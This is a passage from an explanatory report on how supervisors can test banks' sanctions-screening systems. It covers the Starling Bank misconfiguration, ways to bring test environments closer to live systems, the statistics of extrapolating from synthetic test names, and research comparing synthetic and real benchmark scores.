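From July 2017 to January 2023, Starling, a British bank that operates through a smartphone app, screened its individual customers against a small fraction of the UK sanctions list. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a wrong setting limited the comparison to people with UK citizenship or residence, who made up 39 of the 3,088 sanctioned persons, or 1.3%. Starling grew from tens of thousands of customers to about 3.5 million over that period. At least one sanctioned person opened an account.

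In March 2021, the FCA wrote to Starling that it was screening customers only against people with known links to the UK, contrary to the bank's own policy, and had given little reason for accepting the risk. The problem continued for almost two more years before Starling corrected it. The FCA calls the restriction a misconfiguration, but the letter suggests that someone at Starling knew about it and was content with it. The FCA found the problem in a general review of newer banks' controls, without a synthetic test.

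The fault came to light when Starling's compliance staff began a full review of sanctions screening in January 2023 and found that the system had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers since the start of July 2022. Most firms never find a true match, but they should still get some alerts, because innocent people can share a name with someone on the list. A complete lack of alerts is therefore a strong sign of a fault. After Starling corrected the setting and rescreened its whole customer base, it got about 48,000 alerts. Starling had no regular report on the number of alerts, and a supervisor that had asked for one could have noticed that there were none.

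Even a tiny synthetic test would almost certainly have shown the fault too. If a tester had drawn two names at random from the list and spelled them exactly, both would have fallen among the 39 only about once in 6,400 attempts. But the test environment would have needed the same wrong setting. A fresh copy of the system built from the vendor's defaults might have found nearly every name while the live system kept missing them.

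The test would not have shown everything that was wrong, either. Starling screened existing customers only once every 14 days, screened new ones only after they had joined, and didn't screen all its international payments. For the payments it did screen, it used a tool designed for screening customers. Starling had no formal method for testing any of this, and no record of having tested it. The FCA fined the bank £28,959,426 for its screening failures and for opening 54,359 accounts for higher-risk customers after agreeing not to.

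### Bringing the test closer to the live system

A test environment normally contains the matching software, its settings and the lists, but not the data feeds, the daily timetable or the staff. Even the settings may differ from those of the live system. Supervisors can make tests more like live operation in several ways, though methods that cover more of it tend to cost more.

#### Matching settings and short notice

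The easiest step is to make the bank prove that its test system matches the live one. On the day of the test, the bank exports the settings and list versions from both systems, and the tester compares them. Instead of reading thousands of lines, the tester can compare checksums, which are short codes computed from each file that change if anything in the file changes. FIN-FSA required test environments to mimic the live ones, but its public summary doesn't describe such a check. The work should be minor for a bank that runs its own software, but it is harder when a vendor hosts the system and the bank barely understands the settings. The check also proves only that the two systems are alike, so it wouldn't reveal that live payments never reach the software.

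A bank with weeks to prepare can update its lists and loosen its thresholds just for the test. To give it less time, the supervisor could agree the data format and run a sample file months in advance, leave the date open, then send the real file and ask for results the same day. If the file includes names that the government listed that morning, the test also measures the update delay. Short notice would lead to more failed runs and disputes, since the test environment may be busy or out of date when the file arrives. A bank could also keep its copy permanently tuned for a test, so short notice works best together with the comparison of settings.

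#### Test records in the live system

A supervisor could also arrange for a fictitious customer with a listed name to open an account at the bank, or for a small payment in such a name to pass between two accounts there. The tester could then see whether an alert appears, how long staff take to review it, and whether they block the money. This tests most of the screening process against a known right answer. A few such records would have exposed Starling's fault, whatever the state of its test environment.

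The risks are considerable because the live system will treat the record as real. Staff may freeze the account and report it to OFSI. If the payment leaves the bank, other banks may block it and file their own reports. A forgotten test customer can distort the bank's figures for years. The supervisor would need OFSI's agreement beforehand, a confidential register of the records, and a date for deleting them. Someone at the bank has to know about the exercise so that they can stop it if it goes wrong, but if the alert reviewers know, the test no longer measures how they normally work.

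These precautions keep the number of test records small. If a bank catches all 20 in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A test this small is useful for finding a broken connection but not for ranking banks.

#### Reviews of past transactions

A bank can also screen its old records again with a corrected system, which the industry calls a lookback. The FCA considers it good practice to do this before any breach is known or suspected. A lookback uses real customer and payment records, so there is no question of whether the data is realistic, and it can find actual breaches.

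Starling's experience gives an idea of how much work this takes. Rescreening 3.5 million customers took two weeks, and staff then had to review the 48,000 alerts. The review of past payments took from May 2023 to September 2024. It covered 3,988,143 payments and raised 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. If each alert had taken a person ten minutes, the total would have been about 133,000 hours. The review found potential breaches, which Starling reported.

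A sample would be cheaper but would probably miss the few breaches there are. A lookback also finds payments only after the money has gone, and it misses whatever its software can't detect. If the corrected system still can't match a Russian name to its British passport spelling, the review will pass the same customer a second time.

#### Supervised trials on live cases

The FCA already runs trials of AI systems with real customers, called AI Live Testing. The FCA's January 2026 *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* sets out three phases. The firm first discusses its system and the main risks with the FCA and Advai, a company that tests AI systems. They then assess whether the firm's planned tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks. Finally, the firm deploys the system in the market and monitors it, and the parties evaluate the findings together. Each group of firms takes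 part for about six months.

The FCA (2026) announced the second group in April. The eight firms include Barclays and UBS, and their uses of AI include detecting money laundering. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. It has already used examples from the scheme in its October guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the guidance's main subjects as consumers, governance and operational resilience.

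A live trial can show how staff respond to a system's output and how the system handles messy data, which no file of test names can. It takes a lot of expert time, though, and the FCA planned for only about five to ten firms in each group. Mistakes such as a wrongly blocked payment can harm real customers, so the firm needs safeguards and a plan for dealing with harm. Firms that responded to the FCA's proposal also raised concerns about data quality and the transparency of models bought from other companies, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*.

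The scheme also differs from a supervisory test. Firms apply to join and need a well-developed system to be accepted, and the FCA says it is not auditing or certifying them. The results will therefore come from volunteers that are probably better prepared than most firms.

For sanctions screening, the greater difficulty is that true cases are rare. Most firms go years without finding one, so a six-month trial at one bank would most likely produce none. The trial could measure false alerts and review times very well, but to measure misses, the firm would have to place test records among the real ones and take the necessary precautions.

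## When a score on constructed data predicts performance in use

True matches are so rare that a supervisor usually has to estimate how many sanctioned people a bank would miss by looking at how many constructed names its system missed. Weighted averages alone can show how inaccurate this estimate can be.

### Mix and difficulty

Sort the test names into types, such as exact, misspelt and transliterated, and let k stand for any one type. Let pₖ be the share of the test file that belongs to type k, and dₖ the system's detection rate on it. The test score is then a weighted average, where Σ means adding up over all types:

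test score = Σ pₖ dₖ

Real sanctioned customers have their own shares, qₖ, and the system has its own detection rate on real cases of each type, rₖ:

real detection rate = Σ qₖ rₖ

To compare the two, add and subtract Σ qₖ dₖ, which is the score the system would get if the test file had the real mix. This splits the gap in two:

test score − real detection rate = Σ (pₖ − qₖ) dₖ + Σ qₖ (dₖ − rₖ)

The sum containing (pₖ − qₖ) is the mix error, which arises when the file has too many names of one type and too few of another. It is zero if the system does equally well on every type. The sum containing (dₖ − rₖ) is the fidelity error, which arises when synthetic cases are easier or harder than real cases of the same type.

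An invented example shows how large the mix error can be:

| Type of name | Detection rate | Share of test file | Share of real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 98% | 50% | 20% |
| Misspelt | 75% | 40% | 30% |
| Transliterated | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| **All names** | | **83% detected** | **62% detected** |

Both columns describe the same system with a different mix of names. If real transliterated names are also harder than the constructed ones, so that the system finds 30% of them instead of 40%, the real detection rate falls to 57% and the test score is 26 percentage points too high. The mix accounts for 21 of those points and fidelity for the other 5.

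The two errors can also cancel out by luck, so a file with too many exact names but unusually harsh alterations might give one system about the right score and another a badly wrong one.

Statisticians use the same kind of split when a model moves from one population to another. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides the change in performance into covariate shift (different cases) and outcome shift (a different relationship between a case's features and the right answer). In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) separate out a third part for cases that are rare or absent in the original data. In their example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower because Maryland has more of the people the model already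 found difficult, because similar people there have different chances of having a job, or because Maryland has kinds of people the model hardly ever saw in West Virginia.

Cai and colleagues admit that the line between some of these parts is somewhat arbitrary. The split in the formula above is too. If the fidelity error is weighted by the test shares instead of the real ones, the 26 points in the example split into 25 and 1. The total doesn't change, but a supervisor shouldn't infer much from the exact split.

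The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A supervisor that knows the detection rate for each type can correct the mix by recalculating the score with different shares. Correcting fidelity errors requires better cases, and which cases are better depends on the system under test. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, divide the data into small regions and prove that a model's real error can't be lower than its error on synthetic data minus an average gap. The gap measures how differently the model performs on real and synthetic cases from the same region. A constructed name that looks odd to a human can therefore still be a good test if the software is about as likely to make an error on it as on a real one.

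Their result assumes that synthetic cases fall into the regions in the same proportions as real cases, which rules out the mix error. In practice they estimate these proportions from the generator, reasoning that a good generator resembles reality. A supervisor can't easily do this, because nobody knows how sanctioned people's names reach banks.

### Estimating the real mix

Software engineers call the real mix the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use. They have long treated it as an estimate with its own uncertainty. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested AI models that read official web pages and extract the hazard statements for chemicals. They assumed that 20% of requests would be for substances with a single statement, which no model got wrong. When they varied this share between 5% and 35%, the width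 of the range for the failure rate of three models voting together grew from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Anyone who has to guess the mix can vary the guess in the same way and report the resulting range.

For sanctions screening, the range would be much wider. Suppose five of the UAE's 13 true matches had transliterated names. If the 13 were a random sample of all sanctioned customers, the true share of transliterated names could be from 14% to 68%, at 95% confidence. With the detection rates from the table, and exact and misspelt names still in a ratio of two to three, the real detection rate could be from 54% to 78%.

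Known matches aren't a random sample of real matches, because software had to find them. In the example, transliterated names make up half of the real cases. But the system finds most of the exact names and fewer than half of the transliterated ones, so they make up only 32% of the cases it finds. A supervisor that copied the mix of known matches into its test file would make the test too easy.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues explain in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) that giving more weight to a part of the data with few cases increases the influence of chance results in that part on the total. If the file in the example has 5,000 names, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points for the original score and 2.2 points after reweighting to the real mix. With 100 names, ten of them transliterated, the reweighted margin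 is about 16 points. A regulator that suspects a type of name is common in use should therefore include many names of that type, even if it doesn't know the exact share.

### How many test names are enough

Even with the right mix and realistic cases, a score depends on which names happened to be in the file. For n names drawn at random and a detection rate d, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(d(1 − d) ÷ n)

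The Swedish average for exact names in customer screening is 86.3%. A single system with that score on 5,000 randomly drawn names would have a margin of error of about one percentage point.

A perfect score on a short list does not rule out a high miss rate. The Finnish file had only nine names from the national list. If a system misses a share m of such names, it has a (1 − m)⁹ chance of finding all nine. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 28%, so a system that finds all nine could still have a true miss rate of about 28% (a one-sided 95% bound). To show with the same confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, a system would have to find 59 names without a miss. To show that it is below 1%, it would have to find 299.

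These figures assume that each name is a separate piece of evidence. Tunctürk and colleagues submitted nine chemicals ten times each to three models and got 267 usable answers. They point out that the effective sample size is between 9 and 267, because a model that misreads a page once will probably misread it again. When they counted chemicals instead of answers, the upper end of their range for the best model's failure rate rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

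A name file has the same problem if the tester alters each listed name several times. Suppose 5,000 test names come from 500 people, with ten alterations each, and results for the same person's names have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 900 independent names. At the Swedish average for manipulated names, 63.9%, the margin of error grows from 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points.

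A large file also can't make up for unrealistic cases. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together let a test score predict performance on new cases: the test data are independent of the model, they are random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Tuning a system on the test file breaks the first condition. Even if all three hold, the new cases must come from the same population, which for synthetic data means more output from the same generator or list of alterations. The margin of one percentage point describes how the score would vary between such files and doesn't include the mix and fidelity errors.

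### Kinds of case that nobody tested

The formulas so far assume that every real case belongs to a type in the test. Suppose instead that a share u of real cases is of a kind that the tester never thought of, and that the system finds a share R of the rest. Of the untested cases it may find none or all, so

(1 − u)R ≤ real detection rate ≤ (1 − u)R + u

If the rate on types of names in the file (R) is 90%, and 20% of real cases are of types not in the file (u), the real rate is between 72% and 92%. This range is always u wide, and adding more names of the types already in the file doesn't narrow it. R must be the rate on real cases in their real mix. If it is a raw test score, the mix and fidelity errors add to the uncertainty.

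Testers tend to think of the same alterations as software designers, so a system probably does worse on types neither group considered. This makes the middle of the range too optimistic as a best guess. A system could find every name in a file of single changes, like Guernsey's, and still miss the Halifax customer.

*Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a small scale, using a program that recognises clothing in pictures. The task was to estimate, to a set accuracy, the program's error rate when used on both ordinary pictures and pictures rotated by 20 degrees. Labelling only ordinary pictures was never enough, however many were labelled, but labelling some of each kind was. Similarly, a tester with money for a thousand more names would learn more from names with a new type of change than from more names with missing letters.

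Nobody knows u, but a supervisor can get some idea of it by taking real cases that came to light, as Halifax's did, and counting how many fit none of the types in the test file. If three of 20 don't fit, u is probably not 1%. The count is likely to be too low, since the strangest cases are the least likely to come to light.

### What each use of a score requires

A supervisor doesn't always need to know the real detection rate. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, distinguish testing to find defects so that engineers can remove them from testing to gain confidence that software is reliable. Only for reliability is it essential to draw the cases at random from real use. Supervisors also use scores to compare firms and to check whether a firm meets a standard. All four uses require a test environment that matches the live system, but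 they differ in what else they require:

| Use of the score | Test cases | Real mix | Untested types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a defect | One valid case can be enough | Not needed | Harmless |
| Ranking systems | Must not favour one system's design | Needed, unless one system leads on every type | Can reverse the order |
| Checking a minimum | Enough of each type, and no easier than real ones | Not needed if the minimum applies to each type | Lower the guaranteed rate |
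| Estimating real performance | Enough of each type, and as hard as real ones | Needed | Widen the range by their share |

For defects, the mix of test cases matters only when a firm has to decide which defect to fix first. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem for driverless cars, which developers often test on deliberately dangerous situations. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A test that finds many such faults looks productive, but fixing them hardly improves safety. Likewise, the number of defects a regulator's test finds is a poor measure of how many sanctioned people get through screening.

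Rankings usually change less than scores when the test data changes. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers collected a new version of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, models scored 11% to 14% worse than on the original but ranked in the same order. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) also finds that, for language tasks, the mix of test data affects rankings less than it affects scores.

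This is weaker evidence for sanctions screening, where systems differ in which lists and rules are switched on. Suppose system A has the detection rates in the earlier table, and system B finds 95% of exact names, 65% of misspelt names and 60% of transliterated ones. A finds more names than B on the test mix (83% against 79.5%) but fewer on the real mix (62% against 68.5%). If A were ahead on all three types, it would stay ahead whatever the mix, so a supervisor should check the results by type before ranking banks.

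A regulator setting a minimum standard can avoid the mix problem by setting a separate minimum for each type, which is a much better rule than one minimum for the total. A weighted average can't be lower than its smallest component, so a system that finds at least 80% of every type will find at least 80% of any mix of those types. If a fifth of real cases are of untested types, the guarantee falls to 64%. System A would pass an overall minimum of 80% on the test mix but fail a minimum of 80% for each type, because it finds only 40% of transliterated names. Separate minimums require enough test names of each type. With 100 names of a type, a system has to find about 87 to show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 80% of that type.

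Freiesleben and Zezulka set further requirements for decisions based on a score, such as a supervisor's decision to act on the minimum. The decision must reflect what people value, be fair across groups and not harm the wider system. A minimum for detection alone does badly on these requirements, because a bank can meet it just by loosening its threshold.

Estimating the real detection rate is the most demanding use of constructed data. Zhao and colleagues note that a car can go through 100% of the planned scenarios and its remaining risk will still be unknown, because coverage measures only which situations the testers tried, not how often each occurs. Testing by type can still produce an estimate if the tester knows how common each type is in use and how cases vary within it.

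### Correcting a synthetic score with a few real cases

A supervisor may have many synthetic cases but only a few real ones with known answers. Using the real cases alone leaves a wide margin of error, and treating the synthetic cases as real may give a wrong answer. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to combine both kinds of case. The method was designed for machine-learning predictions, such as protein structures, where real measurements are expensive. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to robot tests, with computer simulations in place of the predictions.

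For a screening test, the tester would build a synthetic twin for each of n real cases, using the same method that produced the main test file, and run both through the system. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the system finds real case i and 0 if it misses it, and let fᵢ be the same for its twin. The tester also runs N further synthetic cases, with results fⱼ. The estimate is

real detection rate ≈ (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

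The left-hand average is the ordinary synthetic score. The right-hand one, which statisticians call the rectifier, measures how much better or worse the system does on real cases than on their twins. The 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(variance of (Y − f) ÷ n + variance of f ÷ N)

Take an invented case with 100 pairs and 5,000 further synthetic names, of which the system finds 83%:

| | Real case found | Real case missed | Total |
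|---|---|---|---|
| Twin found | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Twin missed | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The system finds 80% of the twins but only 70% of the real cases, so the rectifier is −10 points and the estimate is 73%, with a margin of error of 8.1 points. The 100 real cases alone would give 70%, with a margin of 9.0 points. Without synthetic data, the tester would need about 122 real cases to reach the smaller margin, so the 5,000 synthetic names reduce the number of real cases needed by about 22. More synthetic names would barely reduce the margin, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

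Badithela and colleagues found a similar reduction in real trials. They tested a robot arm on picking up about 120 real objects, most of them toy kitchen items, and on digital copies of the same objects. With 60 real-simulated pairs and 700 more simulated objects, they needed over 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. The extra simulated objects came from separate digital libraries and were filtered to resemble the real ones, so the guarantee depends on how close that resemblance was.

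#### When the twins are a poor guide

The correction removes the bias of the synthetic cases, however bad those cases are, but it can leave a wider margin than using the real cases alone. If results on the real cases and their twins were unrelated, the margin in the example would be 12.0 points instead of 8.1. In another robot experiment, the correlation was about −0.05, and adding simulations did not help.

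*PPI++* (2023), a refinement of the method, uses the pairs to estimate how much weight to give the synthetic results, and gives them less when they are uninformative. According to its abstract, the resulting intervals "always improve on" those from real data alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only for large samples, because a small sample also gives a poor estimate of the weight. For data that follow a bell curve, the refinement helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 pairs but 0.30 for 13.

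Results scored as found or missed don't follow a bell curve, so this is only a rule of thumb for screening tests. The intervals can also be too narrow when the sample is small. In an experiment on protein data with 20 real labels, Mani and colleagues found that the refined method's intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the real labels alone. They recommend splitting the sample and using one half to set the weight for the other.

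#### When the real cases are the wrong ones

For sanctions screening, the more serious problem is where the real cases come from. The formula requires them to be a random sample of the cases the supervisor cares about, and the further synthetic cases to represent the same population. If a bank supplied only the sanctioned customers that its own system had found, the example's sample would shrink to the 70 cases in the left-hand column. The system finds all 70 by definition, and 66 of their twins, or 94%. The rectifier would therefore change from −10 to about +6 points, and the estimate would rise to 89%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected synthetic score.

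Some versions of prediction-powered inference allow the labelled cases to have a different mix from the rest. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) provides one that also works directly for detection and false-alert rates. But these methods usually require every kind of case to have a reasonable chance of being labelled, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. A sanctioned customer whose name is spelled in a way that every bank's software misses has almost no chance of being labelled, so reweighting cannot correct for the absence of such customers.

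Checking random customers by hand would avoid this bias but would find almost no sanctioned people. With 13 true matches in 15 million records, fewer than one in a hundred random samples of 10,000 would contain one. Random checks are useful for measuring false alerts, because innocent customers are plentiful, but the supervisor hardly needs synthetic data for that.

A more promising source is sanctioned customers who were discovered in some other way, for example through a criminal investigation, a leak of company records or an alert at a different bank. These aren't a random sample either, but at least their discovery didn't depend on the software under test. A supervisor could also pool them, since it can run a name as one bank recorded it through every other bank's system. If the twins were as informative as in the example, about 66 such cases would give a margin of 10 percentage points,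 compared with the 81 needed without synthetic data.

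## Experiments that compare synthetic test scores with real ones

Supervisors have found too few sanctioned customers to check a synthetic detection rate against a real one. Researchers in other fields often have thousands of real cases with known answers, so they can test the same systems on both real and synthetic data and measure the difference in scores. They have done this with bank and medical records, photographs, and questions for language models.

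### Small groups and new populations

A model may work well on average but badly for an ethnic minority that makes up 1% of the records. A real test set will contain few people from that group, so the estimate of the model's performance for them is very imprecise. In 2023, Van Breugel and colleagues tried to improve that estimate by adding synthetic records.

The researchers trained CTGAN, a neural network that generates artificial table rows, on the real test set. They used it to generate as many records for each small group as the largest group had, then scored the model on those records. To check the estimates, they held back a set of real records about nine times as large as the test set and treated the model's score on it as the truth. They repeated this with ten random test sets for each of five medical and financial datasets.

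Although the generator is trained only on the test set, its output can give a better estimate for a small group than the test set itself, because the generator can use patterns that groups share. If income rises with age in much the same way in every group, the generator can learn that pattern from all the data and needs only a few members of the small group to estimate how that group differs.

For groups defined by two features, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 percentage points with synthetic data and 20.3 with the real test set alone. Even the smaller error is far too large for deciding whether a firm meets a minimum of, say, 80%.

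The result also depended heavily on the generator. The table shows the errors, in percentage points, for five racial groups in a census dataset, using CTGAN and two other kinds of generator.

| Group's share of records | CTGAN | Normalising flow | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.3 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| 9% | 17.6 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 20.5 | 24.1 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 26.0 | 37.7 |

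CTGAN's estimates were very accurate for four of the groups but off by 17.6 points for the second largest. Van Breugel and colleagues recommend training several generators and treating a wide spread in their estimates as a warning. That works only if the generators make different mistakes, and the reported spread around the 17.6-point error is only 0.3 points. Without the large real dataset, nobody would have known which of the five estimates to distrust.

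In another experiment, the researchers trained seven models to predict deaths among American prostate cancer patients, then used synthetic data to estimate how accurate the models would be in Britain. They took a few basic facts about the British patients, such as their ages, and had the generator fill in the rest of each record as it would for an American. The resulting estimates differed from the true accuracy by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 points for the ordinary American test set, and ranked the models correctly. The estimates were much worse when the researchers used only one fact about the British patients.

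This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to test a system on a population they can't fully observe. But the researchers had first balanced both datasets so that half the patients had died, whereas 94% of the original American patients survived. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about rare outcomes, the kind a financial supervisor cares about.

Van Breugel and colleagues report that their method adds nothing when real data is plentiful. For groups with fewer than ten real members, where the uncertainty ranges were 10 to 20 points wide, they advise collecting more data. A supervisor of sanctions screening with only the UAE's 13 true matches would be close to that limit even before dividing the matches into types.

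### A 2025 attempt to estimate the true error

Hoang Thanh and colleagues also turned their proof about regions of similar cases, described in the previous section, into a method. They start with 500 real labelled cases and generate many synthetic cases around each. Near a real case that the model gets wrong, they keep synthetic cases that it also gets wrong. From these they calculate a figure that the model's true error rate should exceed, with high probability.

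They tried eight kinds of model on three datasets and compared the selected cases with a plain sample from the same generator. Averaged over the eight models, the error rates were:

| Dataset | True error | Plain synthetic sample | Selected synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants (CREDIT) | 21.7% | 26.7% | 19.7% |
| Bank marketing (BANK) | 10.5% | 20.5% | 9.5% |
| Census incomes (ADULT) | 19.6% | 18.7% | 18.1% |

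The plain sample gave roughly correct error rates on the income data but doubled them on the bank data, where it also changed the ranking of the eight models. A decision tree had the lowest true error, at 9.4%, and the highest synthetic error, at 24.3%. The true errors were close together, so the correct order mattered little, but a supervisor who saw only the synthetic results would have thought the decision tree much worse than the rest.

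The selected cases did better, but they give only a minimum for the error rate. A supervisor could use that minimum to show that a system fails a standard, but not that it meets one.

The experiment was also unusually favourable to synthetic data, because Hoang Thanh and colleagues trained the generator on the same real records (70% of each dataset) that they used to calculate the true error. A tester with that many labelled records could use them as the test. Even with this advantage, the plain synthetic sample gave a badly wrong estimate of the error on the bank data.

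Small choices in training also affected the estimates. For one model with a true error of 10.9% on the bank data, CTGAN gave an estimate of 22.2% in the main experiment and 12.1% in a later one with different training settings. In the later experiment, TVAE gave the closest plain estimates for two of the three models tested, although it had been by far the worst generator in van Breugel and colleagues' comparison. Supervisors seem to have no generator they could adopt as generally reliable.

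### Training and testing on the same generator

Synthetic test scores are biased when the system under test was trained on data from the same generator that produced the test. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) trained models on synthetic records, then tested them on new records from the same generator and on real ones. Across five datasets, the models scored an average of 0.841 on the synthetic test and 0.738 on real data, where 1 is perfect.

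Synthetic test scores can be too high because a generator that follows its source data too closely reproduces chance patterns in that data as if they were general rules. A model trained on the generator's output learns these patterns, which raises its score on a synthetic test that contains them too. In one artificial dataset, the model scored 0.819 on the synthetic test and 0.508 on real cases. On the census data, however, the two scores were almost equal, and on Covid-19 records the synthetic score was 0.08 lower.

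Rankings changed as well, because complex models are better at learning a generator's accidental rules. On the American prostate cancer data, logistic regression, a simple method, ranked first of seven models on real patients. On the synthetic test, it ranked fourth and XGBoost, a more complex method, ranked first, although XGBoost ranked only fourth on real patients. Results varied between runs by more than the gaps between neighbouring models, so the rankings are weaker evidence than the averages.

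The remedy was to train up to 20 generators from different random starting points and test each model on the output of generators that had not supplied its training data. With 20 generators, the average score fell to 0.724, slightly below the real score, and all seven models were ranked correctly. The generators still learned from the same real records, so any peculiarity in those records would affect them all.

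This matters if regulators publish synthetic data for firms to develop their systems on. A firm that trains on the published data will have an unfair advantage in a test made with the same generator, even if it has never seen the test cases. The regulator should at least use a separately trained generator for the test, and preferably different source data.

### Why the usual quality checks do not validate a test

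Makers of synthetic data usually offer two kinds of evidence of its quality, one of which is that it resembles real data. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a common test of this resemblance, in which a program tries to tell real and synthetic records apart. If the program does poorly, the synthetic data counts as realistic.

The other check is to train on synthetic data and test on real data. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) defines a "utility gap" for this. The tester trains one set of models on real records and another on synthetic records, tests both on the same real data, and takes the difference between their average scores. A gap near zero means the synthetic records are about as useful for training as the real ones.

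Neither check measures whether a system gets the same score on synthetic cases as on real ones, which is what a supervisor needs to know. Suppose that 20% of real cases are borderline, and that a system is right on 95% of the clear cases and 50% of the borderline ones. Its real accuracy is 86%. If a generator produces only 4% borderline cases, the same system scores 93% on the synthetic test. The utility gap could still be zero, because the clear cases may be enough to learn the right rule from. Most of the synthetic records would also look realistic, because the problem is that there are too few borderline cases.

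In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar built generators with different numbers of layers. Models trained on the output of each did about equally well on real patients, so the generators would have scored about the same on the training check. When the same models were tested on synthetic data instead, the scores were much higher for the deeper generators.

Resemblance to real data is also an unreliable guide to how well a synthetic test works. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 12 synthetic collections of faces were from real ones, using a standard statistical distance between sets of images. The collections furthest from real photographs made poor tests, so a minimum of resemblance does seem necessary. Beyond that minimum, resemblance was a poor predictor of test quality. For example,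 CemiFace was closer to real photographs than Vec2Face, but Vec2Face was much better at ranking recognition programs.

The checks are therefore useful for rejecting bad data. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also found that the best collections for training tended to be the best for testing, although SynFace was weak for training and comparatively better for testing. Passing both checks is a reason to compare synthetic test scores with real ones, but doesn't replace that comparison.

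### Faces and drone photographs

Face recognition is a good parallel to sanctions screening because both report a match when a similarity score passes a threshold. Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran 24 recognition programs on the 12 synthetic collections and on seven established real ones. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 if the programs rank in the same order on two tests, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

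The best two collections, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had an average correlation of 0.87 with the real tests, close to the real tests' correlation with each other. The worst, ControlFace10k, had a correlation of −0.52, so it tended to rank weaker programs above stronger ones. SynMulti-PIE, at 0.03, was useless for ranking. MorphFace and Vec2Face did better even though they were designed for training and the other two were designed for testing.

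Absolute scores carried over less well, especially at strict thresholds. Overall accuracy on MorphFace differed from accuracy on the real tests by an average of 3 percentage points. The share of true matches that the programs missed differed by 9 points when the researchers set the threshold to allow a false match in one in 100 pairs of different people, and by 24 points when they allowed no false matches. The strictest threshold depends on a few pairs of strangers who look very similar, and a generator can easily get such rare cases wrong. The false alert rate at a bank that screens millions of innocent customers also depends on rare lookalikes.

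In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) obtained opposite results from two tests of programs that find objects in drone photographs. In one, they used an image generator to add debris to real photographs of roads, then had people check the images and mark the debris. They compared four programs on 200 of these images and 76 real ones. The detection rates below are calculated from their figures for objects and correct detections per image.

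| Program | Detection rate, real | Detection rate, synthetic | False alerts per image, real | False alerts per image, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62% | 61% | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48% | 42% | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 37% | 36% | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 41% | 43% | 1.91 | 10.24 |

Detection rates were similar on synthetic and real images, differing by no more than six points for any program. False alerts matched poorly, and Rex-Omni's rose more than fivefold on synthetic images. On a score that combines the two measures, all four programs did worse on synthetic images but ranked in the same order. Gemini came first in all 10,000 random resamplings of each test, while the order of the other three was less certain.

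The second comparison tested four other programs on detecting people and vehicles in 1,610 real and 446 synthetic images, and their ranking differed between the two sets. All four scored higher on the synthetic images, but Faster R-CNN, the best program on real images, came last on synthetic ones. Three of the six pairs of programs ranked in the opposite order.

The synthetic images showed scenes such as fires, illegal fishing and street vending, while the real ones came from a general collection of drone photographs. The swap may therefore be due as much to the different subjects as to the use of synthetic images. The four real scores were also close together, and Zhi and colleagues did not calculate their uncertainty. However, when they compared the synthetic images with real photographs of the same kinds of scene, they found large differences. People appeared in 81% of the real photographs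 of illegal parking and in none of the synthetic ones, and very small objects were scarce throughout the synthetic images. A tester could find such differences by counting what appears in each set of images.

### Test questions written by language models

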